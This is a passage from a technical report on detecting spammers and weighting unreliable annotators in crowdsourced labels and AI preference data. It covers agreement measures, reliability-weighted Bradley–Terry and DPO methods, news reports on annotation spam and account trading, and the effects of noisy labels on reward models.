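| MACE, assuming people either try or don't | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It did badly on word meanings because nearly everyone correctly gave the same few answers, and its formula treats most of that agreement as chance. The better scores made less difference to the final labels. Compared with a simple majority, MACE raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on the sentences and from 93% to 94% on the events. Both methods reached 99% on word meanings.

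Agreement is an especially poor guide to how many annotators to remove. Hovy and colleagues note that removing the annotator who agrees least always raises the average agreement of those who remain, even if that annotator's work was good. An organiser who keeps removing people to raise agreement will end up with only one annotator. MACE instead keeps every annotator and gives the weak ones less influence.

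CrowdTruth, another common method, adjusts agreement for the difficulty of the question. An annotator's score is their agreement with other annotators multiplied by their agreement with the combined label. Disagreement on an ambiguous question lowers the score less than disagreement on a clear one, and high-scoring annotators' answers count for more. Since the scores for people and questions depend on each other, the program recalculates them until they stabilize.

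### Answer patterns and timing

The order of an annotator's answers can also reveal spamming. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, calculate how often each annotator repeats or switches their answer after a yes and after a no. They compare these frequencies with those expected from three kinds of spamming: nearly always giving the same answer, alternating between answers, and guessing at random. They set each cut-off for spamming so that it would flag 5% of honest annotators.

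In simulations with about 80 questions, the method missed 0.4% of the spammers who favoured one answer and 5.5% of those who alternated. But it missed 82% of the random guessers, and 44% even with 2,000 questions. When an organiser shuffles the questions, the correct answers also form a random sequence, so a guesser's sequence looks like an honest worker's.

Ba and colleagues then applied the method to people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face.

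| Group | People | Flagged | Flagged and below average accuracy | Flagged and faster than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 160 | 29 | 22 | 18 |
| Prolific, a platform popular with researchers | 138 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| US airport security officers | 152 | 13 | 4 | 8 |

If flags were unrelated to accuracy, about half of the flagged people would be below average. The flags were informative on Mechanical Turk but not in the other two groups. The officers were unpaid volunteers with professional training, and Ba and colleagues think the flagged ones were probably not spammers.

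They use speed as supporting evidence, since a spammer wants to finish quickly. But some people are fast and accurate, and time limits make everyone hurry. Of the eight flagged officers who were also faster than average, only three were less accurate than average.

The paper's other test removes one annotator at a time and measures how much the fit of a statistical model changes. It flagged only 11 people across the three groups, all of them less accurate than average. This test finds people whose answers differ most from everyone else's. Those people are usually wrong on face matching, which has right answers, but on a question of opinion they may hold a minority view.

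### Annotators who collude

Colluding annotators distort agreement scores, as did the people who copied from one website in the earlier example. Suppose three people submit the same set of random answers, and two others answer honestly and are each right 80% of the time. Each colluder agrees with the other annotators 75% of the time on average, and each honest annotator about 55%, so a filter based on agreement would remove the honest pair first.

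Control questions and unusually close agreement between annotators can expose copying. But close agreement is weak evidence when the questions are easy, since honest annotators will agree on those too. Repeatedly making the same mistakes is stronger evidence.

### Testing the filters on known spammers

Most studies test their filters on simulated spammers, because organisers usually delete the real ones' answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept suitable records. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators had classed 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the work, on a seven-point scale. Its creators had classed 40 of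 the workers (19%) as spammers. In both datasets, everyone answered every question. Both record opinions, so a useful filter has to remove spammers without removing people who disagree.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE's θ, by CrowdTruth score and by average Cohen's kappa, and compared these rankings with a random one. They removed annotators from the bottom of each ranking up and measured how accurately this separated spammers from genuine annotators.

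On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody when they removed less than 10% of the annotators, and they did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. In the survey, no method did better than removing nobody at any cut-off. A correct removal raises this measure as much as a mistaken one lowers it, so at least half of the people removed from the survey were genuine at every cut-off. Because only about one person in five was a spammer, a filter can find spammers better than chance and still do no better than removing nobody.

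The best result came from filtering out 4% of the 123 people, or about five. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 spammers would remain in the data.

Counting people treats a wrongly removed annotator and a missed spammer as equally harmful, but one may do more harm than the other. Fleisig and colleagues therefore also measured how far each item's average rating was from the average among genuine annotators. In the survey, this distance changed little while the filters removed less than 5% of people, and then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. Every method eventually made the averages less accurate. The filters also tended to make the ratings less varied, CrowdTruth most of all.

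Filtering out suspected spammers can distort an average even when there are no spammers. Suppose 100 genuine annotators rate a comment, and 20 of them, who also disagree with the majority on similar comments, call it harmful. If the organiser removes the ten people who agree least with the rest, all ten will probably come from this group. The share who call the comment harmful then falls from 20% to 11%.

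To find out why the filters missed so many spammers, Fleisig and colleagues looked at how varied each person's answers were. Most spammers were similar to everyone else on both this measure and the filters' scores. Those who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time. Their answers were less random than those of genuine annotators, whereas Raykar and Yu had introduced spammers as people who assign labels at random.

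Tests with simulated spammers confirmed that the difference matters. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods did clearly better than removing nobody. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, because these spammers agreed with many other annotators. MACE found every such spammer in DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated that answer as correct and rated the spammers as the most reliable annotators.

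The two datasets in Fleisig and colleagues' study cannot establish how spammers usually behave. The datasets' creators identified spammers using manual checks, attention checks, timing and the answers themselves. If they treated repetitive answers as a sign of spamming, people who gave such answers will be over-represented among the known spammers. Any spammers they missed count as genuine. Ba and colleagues' results have a similar problem, because their method misses most random guessers. Of the 29 people they flagged on Mechanical Turk, 18 favoured one answer and only five seemed to guess at random. Neither of Fleisig and colleagues' datasets had questions with right answers, and neither can test weights based on skips, because everyone answered every question. Their study does show that filters which work on simulated guessers can fail on real spammers.

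### When spammers give fixed answers

Spammers who always give the same answer matter for weighting as well as filtering. Random guesses partly cancel out, but spammers who all say no push every result in the same direction. The next table uses the first case from the previous section's six-rule table, in which everyone skips half the questions, and compares its seven random guessers with seven spammers who always say no. Yes and no are equally common, and the figures again show the chance that all three combined answers are right.

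| Rule | Spammers guess at random | Spammers always say no |
|---|---|---|
| μ^(−n) weights | 87% | 41% |
| Spammer formula | 91% | 61% |
| Equal weights | 91% | 61% |
| Log-odds weights based on n | 94% | 89% |
| Full sets dropped, equal weights for the rest | 92% | 92% |

With equal weights, the honest annotators favor the correct answer by nine votes on average. Seven fixed "no" votes reduce this lead to two when the true answer is yes, so the crowd gets nearly a third of those questions wrong. It gets almost none wrong when the true answer is no.

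The spammer formula fails because it uses only the average chance that a spammer gets every question right. If all eight classes are equally common, that chance is one in eight for both kinds of spammer, so the formula treats them the same. The log-odds weights also assume random guesses, but they do better because they give full sets much less weight. Dropping full sets protects against both kinds of spammer, but it discards too many honest answers when people rarely skip, as the previous section showed.

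An organiser with enough answers from each person can use the Dawid–Skene model, which gives no weight to someone who always says no. When there are only a few questions, it is easier to change how they are asked. For each annotator and question, the organiser can choose at random whether to ask if a consonant is voiced or if it is unvoiced. A spammer who always says no then supports each side about half the time, like a random guesser, and accuracy with equal weights returns to 91%. Shuffling which of two AI answers appears on the left has the same effect on preference labels.

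Reversing questions does not help find the spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' data whose answers resembled everyone else's. For these spammers, the researchers recommend using evidence beyond the ordinary answers, such as control questions, time spent and each person's previous record.

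## Applying annotator weights to preference comparisons

A pair of AI answers often has only one label, so there is no vote to weight, but the organiser can still judge annotators by their record across many pairs. A reward model trained on the whole crowd's labels predicts which answer in each pair is preferred, and these predictions replace the majority answer as the standard. An annotator who often contradicts the most confident predictions is probably careless or has unusual taste. Because the model's training data includes that annotator's labels, the reward scores and annotator reliabilities depend on each other and have to be estimated together, often by expectation–maximisation.

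### What guessing does to preference rates

Suppose careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B at a rate P, and a share ε of all labels are random guesses. The recorded rate is then

(1 − ε)P + ε/2.

The table shows the effect when one label in five is a guess. The inferred gap is the score difference implied by the recorded rate under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Careful annotators who prefer A | True score gap | Recorded rate | Inferred gap | Share of the gap that remains |
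|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.16 | 80% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 70% | 0.85 | 77% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 | 62% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 46% |

The better answer still gets the higher score, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. No inferred gap can exceed log 9, or 2.20, because even a far worse answer wins half of the guesses. This distortion affects reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Because the gaps shrink unevenly, the developer can't restore them by multiplying all the scores by a single factor.

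Guessing also produces win rates that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit. Suppose A's true score is 1.10 above B's, and B's is 1.10 above C's, so that A should beat C 90% of the time. With guessing, the recorded rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 82% for A over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two 70% rates imply that A beats C 84.5% of the time.

The order of the scores is reliable only if guessing is equally common in every comparison. Suppose careful annotators would prefer A to C 75% of the time and B to C 80%, so B is the better answer. If only careful annotators compare A with C, but half the labels comparing B with C are guesses, B's recorded rate drops to 65% and A gets a higher score than B. A correction that uses one guessing rate for the whole crowd can't fix this, which is the main reason to estimate each annotator's reliability separately.

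### Annotators who always pick the first answer

A spammer who always clicks the first answer does more damage when the answers appear in a fixed order. Suppose 20% of labels come from such spammers and a developer always shows the new model's answer first. If careful annotators prefer the new model at rate P, its recorded win rate is 0.8P + 0.2. When the two models are equally good, the new one appears to win 60% of the time. It appears to be the better model whenever P exceeds 37.5%, so these spammers can reverse the models' ranking.

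Random ordering removes this bias. For a pair with a true rate of 75%, the recorded rate is 80% when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 70%, the same as with random guessing. The organiser should randomise the order separately for each annotator and pair, and record it. An annotator who chose the first answer 130 times out of 200 is then easy to notice, because that is more than four standard deviations from an even split.

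The statistical model can also include the recorded order. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes FactorBT, a 2019 model that does this. In FactorBT, an annotator judges the answers by their scores with some probability, and otherwise chooses based only on irrelevant features such as screen position. The model estimates how strongly each person responds to these features. If position has no effect on someone, FactorBT reduces to the guessing formula above.

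### Ties and "cannot decide"

Some organisers let annotators record a tie. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, assume that people cannot reliably compare two items when they perceive a difference below some cut-off, so a tie is the natural counterpart of a skip. It is still worth offering "these are equally good" and "I cannot decide" as separate options, because annotators may be undecided only because they know nothing about the subject.

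A tie is evidence that the gap between two answers is small. Forcing a choice or deleting the tie loses this evidence. Suppose 45 of 100 annotators prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference. If the 40 have to choose and guess, A gets about 65% of the labels, which implies a gap of 0.62. If the organiser deletes the ties, A gets 75% and the gap is 1.10, the same as if 75 of the 100 annotators had preferred A and 25 had preferred B.

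When each pair has only one label, forcing a tie into a preference produces a label in a random direction, which the reward model can't distinguish from a real preference. Deleting the tie removes the whole pair. For example, if annotators often call a long answer and a short one equally good, deleting those ties removes the evidence that length made no difference to them.

One simple repair is to count a tie as half a label for each answer. In the example, this gives the same gap as forced guessing, 0.62, but without the chance variation. Another is to treat a tie as a third outcome, as Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. If the answers' scores are a and b, then

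P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b − δ))) and P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − a − δ))),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number δ sets how large a difference has to be before people express a preference. For the 100 annotators above, the best fit has δ = 0.97 and a gap of 0.77.

Forcing annotators to choose between nearly equal responses also makes good annotators look unreliable. If 40% of an annotator's pairs are close and they have to guess on those, they will agree with the true preference on only 77% of all pairs, even if they agree on 95% of the clear ones. An equally careful annotator who happened to receive clearer pairs would seem more reliable.

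### Two ways to add reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Let P be the Bradley–Terry probability that a careful annotator prefers A. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the true preference. The annotator then records A with probability

qP + (1 − q)(1 − P).

A perfect annotator has q = 1, a random guesser has q = 1/2, and someone who always reports the opposite has q = 0. In the guessing formula, q = 1 − ε/2, where ε is the fraction of labels the annotator guesses, so an annotator who guesses on one label in five has q = 0.9.

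The alternative multiplies the score gap by a coefficient k that belongs to the annotator:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b))).

Here 1 means a careful annotator, 0 a guesser and −1 someone who consistently reverses their answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) compare the two models in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. The models match for annotators who are perfect, random or perfectly reversed, but differ for everyone in between.

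The next table compares an annotator with q = 0.9 to one with k = 0.77. If careful people would choose the better answer 75% of the time, both annotators record it 70% of the time. The last three columns show how strongly a label for the worse answer pulls the two scores together during training.

| Careful rate | Recorded, q = 0.9 | Recorded, k = 0.77 | Pull, no weights | Pull, q = 0.9 | Pull, k = 0.77 |
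|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 70% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 86% | 91% | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 89% | 97% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

Crowd-BT fits an annotator who is sometimes inattentive, because that person makes mistakes on obvious pairs as often as on close ones. The coefficient fits an annotator who tries but cannot make fine distinctions. Control questions with obvious answers can help distinguish the two, because the inattentive annotator will get about one in ten wrong and the other almost none.

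The models also differ in how they weight a label that contradicts a confident prediction. Crowd-BT treats it as a probable misclick and gives it almost no weight. This protects the scores from careless labels, but if the reward model is confidently wrong, the labels that would correct it also have little effect. With the coefficient, labels that contradict the prediction keep most of their influence.

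### Estimating scores and reliability together

Suppose an annotator compared ten pairs, all with a current score gap of 2, and chose the higher-scoring answer eight times. The best estimate of their coefficient k makes the predicted rate 80%, which requires 2k = log 4, so k is 0.69. If they had chosen the higher-scoring answer five times, k would be 0, and if they had chosen it twice, k would be −0.69.

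Real gaps vary and the scores change as the coefficients do. Shejole and colleagues handle this with a form of expectation–maximisation that replaces the logistic function with a simpler quadratic one in each round. Each coefficient then has an exact formula,

k = Σd / (2 Σ κd²),

where d is the score of the chosen item minus the score of the rejected one, and κ is tanh(kd/2)/(2kd), calculated with the previous k (or 1/4 if that is zero). Starting from zero in the example, the first three rounds give 0.60, 0.67 and 0.69. The method then holds the coefficients fixed, solves a set of linear equations for the scores, and repeats. Pairs with small gaps have little effect on k, so an annotator isn't penalised much for disagreeing about close pairs.

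The predictions depend only on the product of the coefficient and the score gap, so the model fits equally well if every score doubles and every coefficient halves. To remove this ambiguity by fixing the scale, Shejole and colleagues standardise the scores, and Hosseini and colleagues set the largest coefficient to 1 or −1.

Fixing the scale isn't enough to compare annotators who label unrelated pairs. Suppose one person compares only computer programs and another compares only poems. If the first person's labels are noisy, that person may be careless or the programs may be close in quality, and there is no way to tell which from the labels. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the scores and coefficients are identifiable, up to scale and sign, if the comparisons link all the items together and the annotators are linked by shared pairs. But in their robot experiments no two annotators label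 the same pair, so the only link is the reward model, which applies what it learns from one person's pairs to everybody else's. How well that works depends on how similar the pairs are, so an organiser who plans to weight annotators should have them share some pairs.

### The sign problem and the need for a reliable majority

Reversing the sign of every score and every coefficient also leaves the predictions unchanged. In the reversed solution, bad answers score highly, careful annotators have negative coefficients, and people who reverse their answers appear trustworthy. An AI system trained on these scores would learn the opposite of what most annotators wanted. The same ambiguity appeared earlier, when the organiser estimated accuracy from agreement alone.

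Hosseini and colleagues resolve this in their method, TriTrust-PBRL, by starting all scores at zero and giving all annotators equal trust. The first training step is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, in which the majority determines the direction of the scores. After that, trust rises for annotators who agree with the scores, falls towards zero for guessers, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree, whose answers then count as evidence for the opposite choice.

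They tested this with four simulated annotators, running each mixture 200 times. The table shows how often the scores were in the correct order.

| Annotators | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, the method was right about 99% of the time whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. Guessers made little difference to this threshold. A "reliable majority" therefore means that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones, even if most of the crowd is guessing.

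Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on comparisons between recordings of their behaviour. On one robot-arm task, when one of four annotators reversed every preference, the robot trained with their method eventually succeeded in about 85% of attempts. With a method that weighted all annotators equally, the success rate stayed near zero. The difference was smaller when the fourth annotator guessed instead. In a walking task, an annotator who reversed every preference was often more useful than one who guessed. With two reliable annotators, two guessers and 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 if the fifth annotator reversed every preference and 263 if that annotator guessed.

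In the same walking task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 950, while a version using Crowd-BT's formula levelled off at about 850 and later fell to roughly 700. Both formulas can describe the reliable, random and reversed annotators in the simulation, so this gap doesn't show that the coefficient is the better model. How the models were trained seems to have mattered more than the formula. TriTrust-PBRL adds a step that gives low-trust annotators even less influence, and without it the coefficient version levelled off at about 550, below the Crowd-BT version.

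These experiments used only simulated annotators, and consistent reversal is probably rare among real people. An annotator with a negative coefficient may instead have different preferences from the majority, and reversing their labels would then be a serious mistake.

### Results with real comparisons of faces and texts

Shejole and colleagues used two sets of labels from real annotators. In the first, 4,091 people made 250,249 comparisons of which person looked older in photographs. In the second, 624 people made 11,763 comparisons of how difficult passages were to read. The researchers checked the resulting order against the photographed people's actual ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

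| Method | Faces in the right order | Passages in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all annotators equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Weighting improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on the faces, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed control questions with large age differences. It improved accuracy by up to two points on the passages. Neither way of modelling reliability was more accurate on both datasets, but Shejole and colleagues' method was much faster, taking about seven seconds on the faces while Crowd-BT took 138.

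The researchers then added artificial spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of the crowd. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some reversed their answers. Accuracy fell substantially for methods that treated all annotators alike. Methods with a coefficient did best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Weighting therefore seems most useful as protection against unreliable annotators, and adds little once control questions have removed the worst of them.

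Shejole and colleagues also prove that each round of their method gets close to the best possible solution, but their experiments are better evidence for the method because these datasets are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires scores between −0.1 and 0.1, so even the best item would beat the worst only 55% of the time. It also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the product of the numbers of annotators and items, and that product is 37 million for the faces.

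These datasets are easier than most preference data in one respect, because each face appears in about 55 comparisons and one spammer has little influence on its score. Narimanzadeh and colleagues likewise report that repeated comparisons, scored with the Elo system used in chess, are less affected by spam than majority votes on yes/no labels. But an AI answer may appear in only one comparison. Its score then depends on what the reward model has learned from other answers, and neither study tests this case.

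### Weighting labels while training a language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. An answer's score is instead based on how much more likely the language model has become to write it since this training began. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, add Crowd-BT's reliability to DPO and three similar methods. If the language model gives a recorded label a probability of p, and the annotator's reliability is q, the chance that the label is correct is

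qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.05, this chance is 32%. Training then weights the recorded preference by 0.32 and the opposite one by 0.68. The annotator's reliability moves towards the average of these chances over their labels, and training continues with the next batch.

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates find an annotator's true reliability if the language model's predictions already match the true preferences, which is what training is meant to achieve. A model that begins with a strong mistaken preference for long answers will treat correct labels for short answers as errors and lower its reliability estimates for the people who gave them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail with a badly misaligned starting model. They began with models that already followed instructions well, and did not see this failure.

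Cao and colleagues' main experiments don't test annotator weights. The datasets have no annotator identities, and automatic scoring models rather than people supplied the labels, so the researchers used a single reliability for all the labels. The method could therefore only give less weight to surprising labels. It still improved all four training methods on both language models tested, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers.

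The largest gain depends on the starting reliability. For DPO on the Mistral model, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when the starting reliability was 0.9, but only to about 31% when it was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly less than certain, gave 29.7%. Smoothing beat the new method for one of the other training methods on the same model.

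Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 real annotators, and estimated a separate reliability for each person. The adjusted win rate rose by 3.0 points over ordinary DPO for one language model and 4.4 for the other. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating each annotator's reliability separately and how much from discounting surprising labels in general.

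### Methods that need several labels for each pair

If several people label the same pair, the organiser can combine their answers before training. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) ask everyone in the crowd to label every pair. They record a preference for A as +1 and for B as −1, then calculate the covariance between every two annotators' answers. They take the weights from the leading eigenvector of this covariance matrix, which captures its main pattern. If errors are independent, an annotator with accuracy p gets a weight roughly proportional to 2p − 1, which is another form of the linear weight described earlier.

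The researchers simulated 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, most of whom were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. Weighted labels were more accurate than simple majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage grew when people's error rates differed more. In three simulated robot tasks, weighting also produced better-performing robots for a crowd chosen because weighting improved its labels by about four points. It made little difference to the robots' performance for a second crowd, whose weighted and majority labels were about equally accurate.

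The study used no real annotators, and its design would be expensive with real ones. Lambert gives a price of a dollar or more per label, so fifteen labels per pair would cost at least $15. For the same money, an organiser could label 15 different pairs once each.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, a method that requires several labels per pair but doesn't require every annotator to label every pair. It uses the Dawid–Skene model with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) to infer the most probable true answer for each pair, then deletes the pairs it classes as ties.

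This deletes far more data than averaging the labels would. On MultiPref, the share of ties rises from 12% to 29% of the 10,461 pairs. On HelpSteer2, another dataset of human judgements, it rises from 12% to 32% of 11,824 pairs. Huang and colleagues see this as removing noise, since many of these pairs had conflicting labels. But deleting them also deletes the method's estimate that the two answers are about equally good, so the language model is never trained on it. Counting each inferred tie as half a label for each answer would have kept that information.

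RGPO also gives pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree on them. The formula is less selective than it looks:

- A pair on which reliable annotators split evenly still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.
- Tie votes don't count in this step, so if only one person expressed a preference, the pair gets the same weight as one with five votes for A and none for B.
- An annotator's reliability is their average accuracy over the three possible true answers. Someone who guesses, or always says A, scores one third. The average on MultiPref is 0.65, so a spammer has about half the influence of a typical annotator when the method measures agreement. A log-odds weight would give them none.

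The Dawid–Skene step does not have this last problem.

Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with three training methods and two language models, and measured each result on three scores. Of the 36 scores, 32 improved, 15 of them significantly, and four fell slightly. They also tested the two parts of the method separately, using one language model on MultiPref. Ordinary DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6%. Weighting pairs by agreement without inferring new labels gave 35.8%, inferring the labels without the weights gave 37.5%, and doing both gave 38.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the inferred labels and the extra deletions, but the test doesn't show which of those two mattered more.

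RE-PO and RGPO both used DPO on MultiPref, so their results can be listed in one table. The studies trained their models differently, so the table doesn't show which method is better.

| Study and language model | Ordinary DPO | With annotator reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
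| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

The results on HelpSteer2 are harder to interpret because the dataset has labels from real people but doesn't record who gave which label. Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for each item as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on. The estimated reliabilities of these six invented annotators don't measure any person's reliability, but they ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, so the order of the labels carries some information.

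### Judging users by which model they prefer

Chat services sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. The service gets one label per pair, and it can't easily plant control questions because users choose what to ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than someone clicking at random, who will choose it half the time.

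Their model is the guessing formula with an attentiveness η for each user, where η = 1 − ε. If attentive users prefer the stronger model at an average rate μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it at the rate

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Suppose μ is 74% and each user has labelled 50 pairs. A fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times. Chance shifts these counts by three or four in either direction, so 50 labels distinguish these two kinds of user fairly well, but not users with similar attentiveness. The method uses only which model each user chose, not the content of the answers. A user who always clicks the first answer will also look inattentive, as long as the order is random.

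Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. Attentive choices followed a reward model's preferences, and the rest were coin tosses. They then trained a language model with DPO, either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. In the last column, the filter used each user's true attentiveness, which a real service would not know.

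| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering had no effect when the same model wrote both answers, because attentive and careless users then choose each answer half the time. Preference pairs often consist of two answers from one model, so a service would have to change how it generates answers before it could use the method. Very unequal answers can also make DPO training less effective.

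The users were all simulated, and the simulation leaves out differences in μ between them. The main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone, but in practice the stronger model may be much better at programming and only slightly better at recipes. Someone who asks only about recipes might prefer it 60% of the time while paying full attention. If the service assumes a μ of 74%, it will estimate this person's attentiveness at 0.10/0.24, or 42%, and may discard labels that were all given carefully. Cai and Li suggest grouping users who ask about similar subjects, so that each person's choices are compared with a more suitable average.

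## How much bad feedback there is and what it does to trained models

Whether annotator weights are worth using depends on how many bad labels a dataset contains and how much harm those labels do. Reliable figures for the share of spam in commercial preference data are hard to find, but journalists have documented some of the ways spam gets in.

### Spam, traded accounts and chatbots

In June 2025 *Inc.* magazine published a report by Sam Blum based on internal documents from Scale AI, which supplies annotators to AI developers. The documents concern "Bulba Experts", a programme for specialists to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents used "spam" to mean gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Memos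 and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because too few people checked the work, and that some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. One former manager said another team had assigned them 800 spammers at once. Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers.

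None of this shows how much spam reached Google or what it did to Google's models. Landymore only speculates that it might explain the errors in Google's AI search summaries. We also can't use the documents to estimate how many preference labels were guesses, because they describe written work.

A banned spammer can return by getting another account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms. Outlier's pay depends on an annotator's country of residence, so European and American accounts are valuable to people elsewhere. One seller with a Kenyan phone number told an undercover reporter he obtained ten working accounts a day. Another took $100 for an account, then demanded $50 more before handing it over. Other people offered to work on someone else's account for a share of the pay, and one said the Canadian owner of his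 account let him keep half. Outlier said every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

A traded account doesn't necessarily produce spam, since a worker who has bought one has a reason to avoid losing it. But trading distorts annotator weights, because they are assigned to accounts rather than people. Suppose a careful annotator with 90% accuracy and a random guesser each do half the work on one account. The account's accuracy is 70%, which gives it a log-odds weight of 0.85, when the careful annotator should have a weight of 2.20 and the guesser 0. If one person has many accounts, the organiser counts their repeated mistakes as independent evidence.

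Some annotators also have a chatbot do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors improving OpenAI's models were fired for this. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. The dismissals don't show how common the practice is.

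Supervisors at Scale AI could run written answers through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text, but a preference label is a single click, with no text to check. Unlike annotators who guess, those who all consult the same chatbot will agree closely with each other, as the people who copied from one website did in the earlier example, so a method based on agreement will give them large weights.

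### Why low agreement does not measure spam

Published estimates of bad preference labels are usually rates of disagreement. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected figures from earlier papers and concluded that 20–40% of preference labels are "noisy". The figure was 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, and, depending on the dataset, 21–37% for labels from reward models. The 20–40% range measures how often a label differs from some reference, such as an expert's opinion, and the reference may be no more correct than the label. Later papers nonetheless repeat the range as a fact about real datasets.

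Agreement is also low on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations from Anthropic. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. In Wu's study, 50 people recruited online agreed with the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time.

An agreement rate of 63% is compatible with no spam at all. If a share P of careful annotators prefers the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². If a share ε of all labels are random guesses, the distance between this figure and 50% shrinks by a factor of (1 − ε)². Each of these three crowds would have an agreement rate of 63%:

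| Careful annotators who prefer the more popular answer | Labels that are guesses |
|---|---|
| 75.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 49% |

The organiser can't tell these crowds apart from the agreement rate alone, but control questions with obvious answers would help.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems, because people can write a plausible reason for a preference they never expressed. Each of Wu's participants compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the participant's choice and asked for a reason. Participants pointed out the swap only 9% of the time. In the other cases, their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. Wu concludes that preferences are unstable, but participants had chosen before the swap, so failing to notice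 it doesn't show that they chose carelessly.

### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the damage from bad labels, researchers flip a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one. A random guess matches a careful label half the time, so guessing on 20% of the labels corresponds to a flip rate of 10%. Most experiments test flip rates up to 40%, which corresponds to guessing on 80% of the labels.

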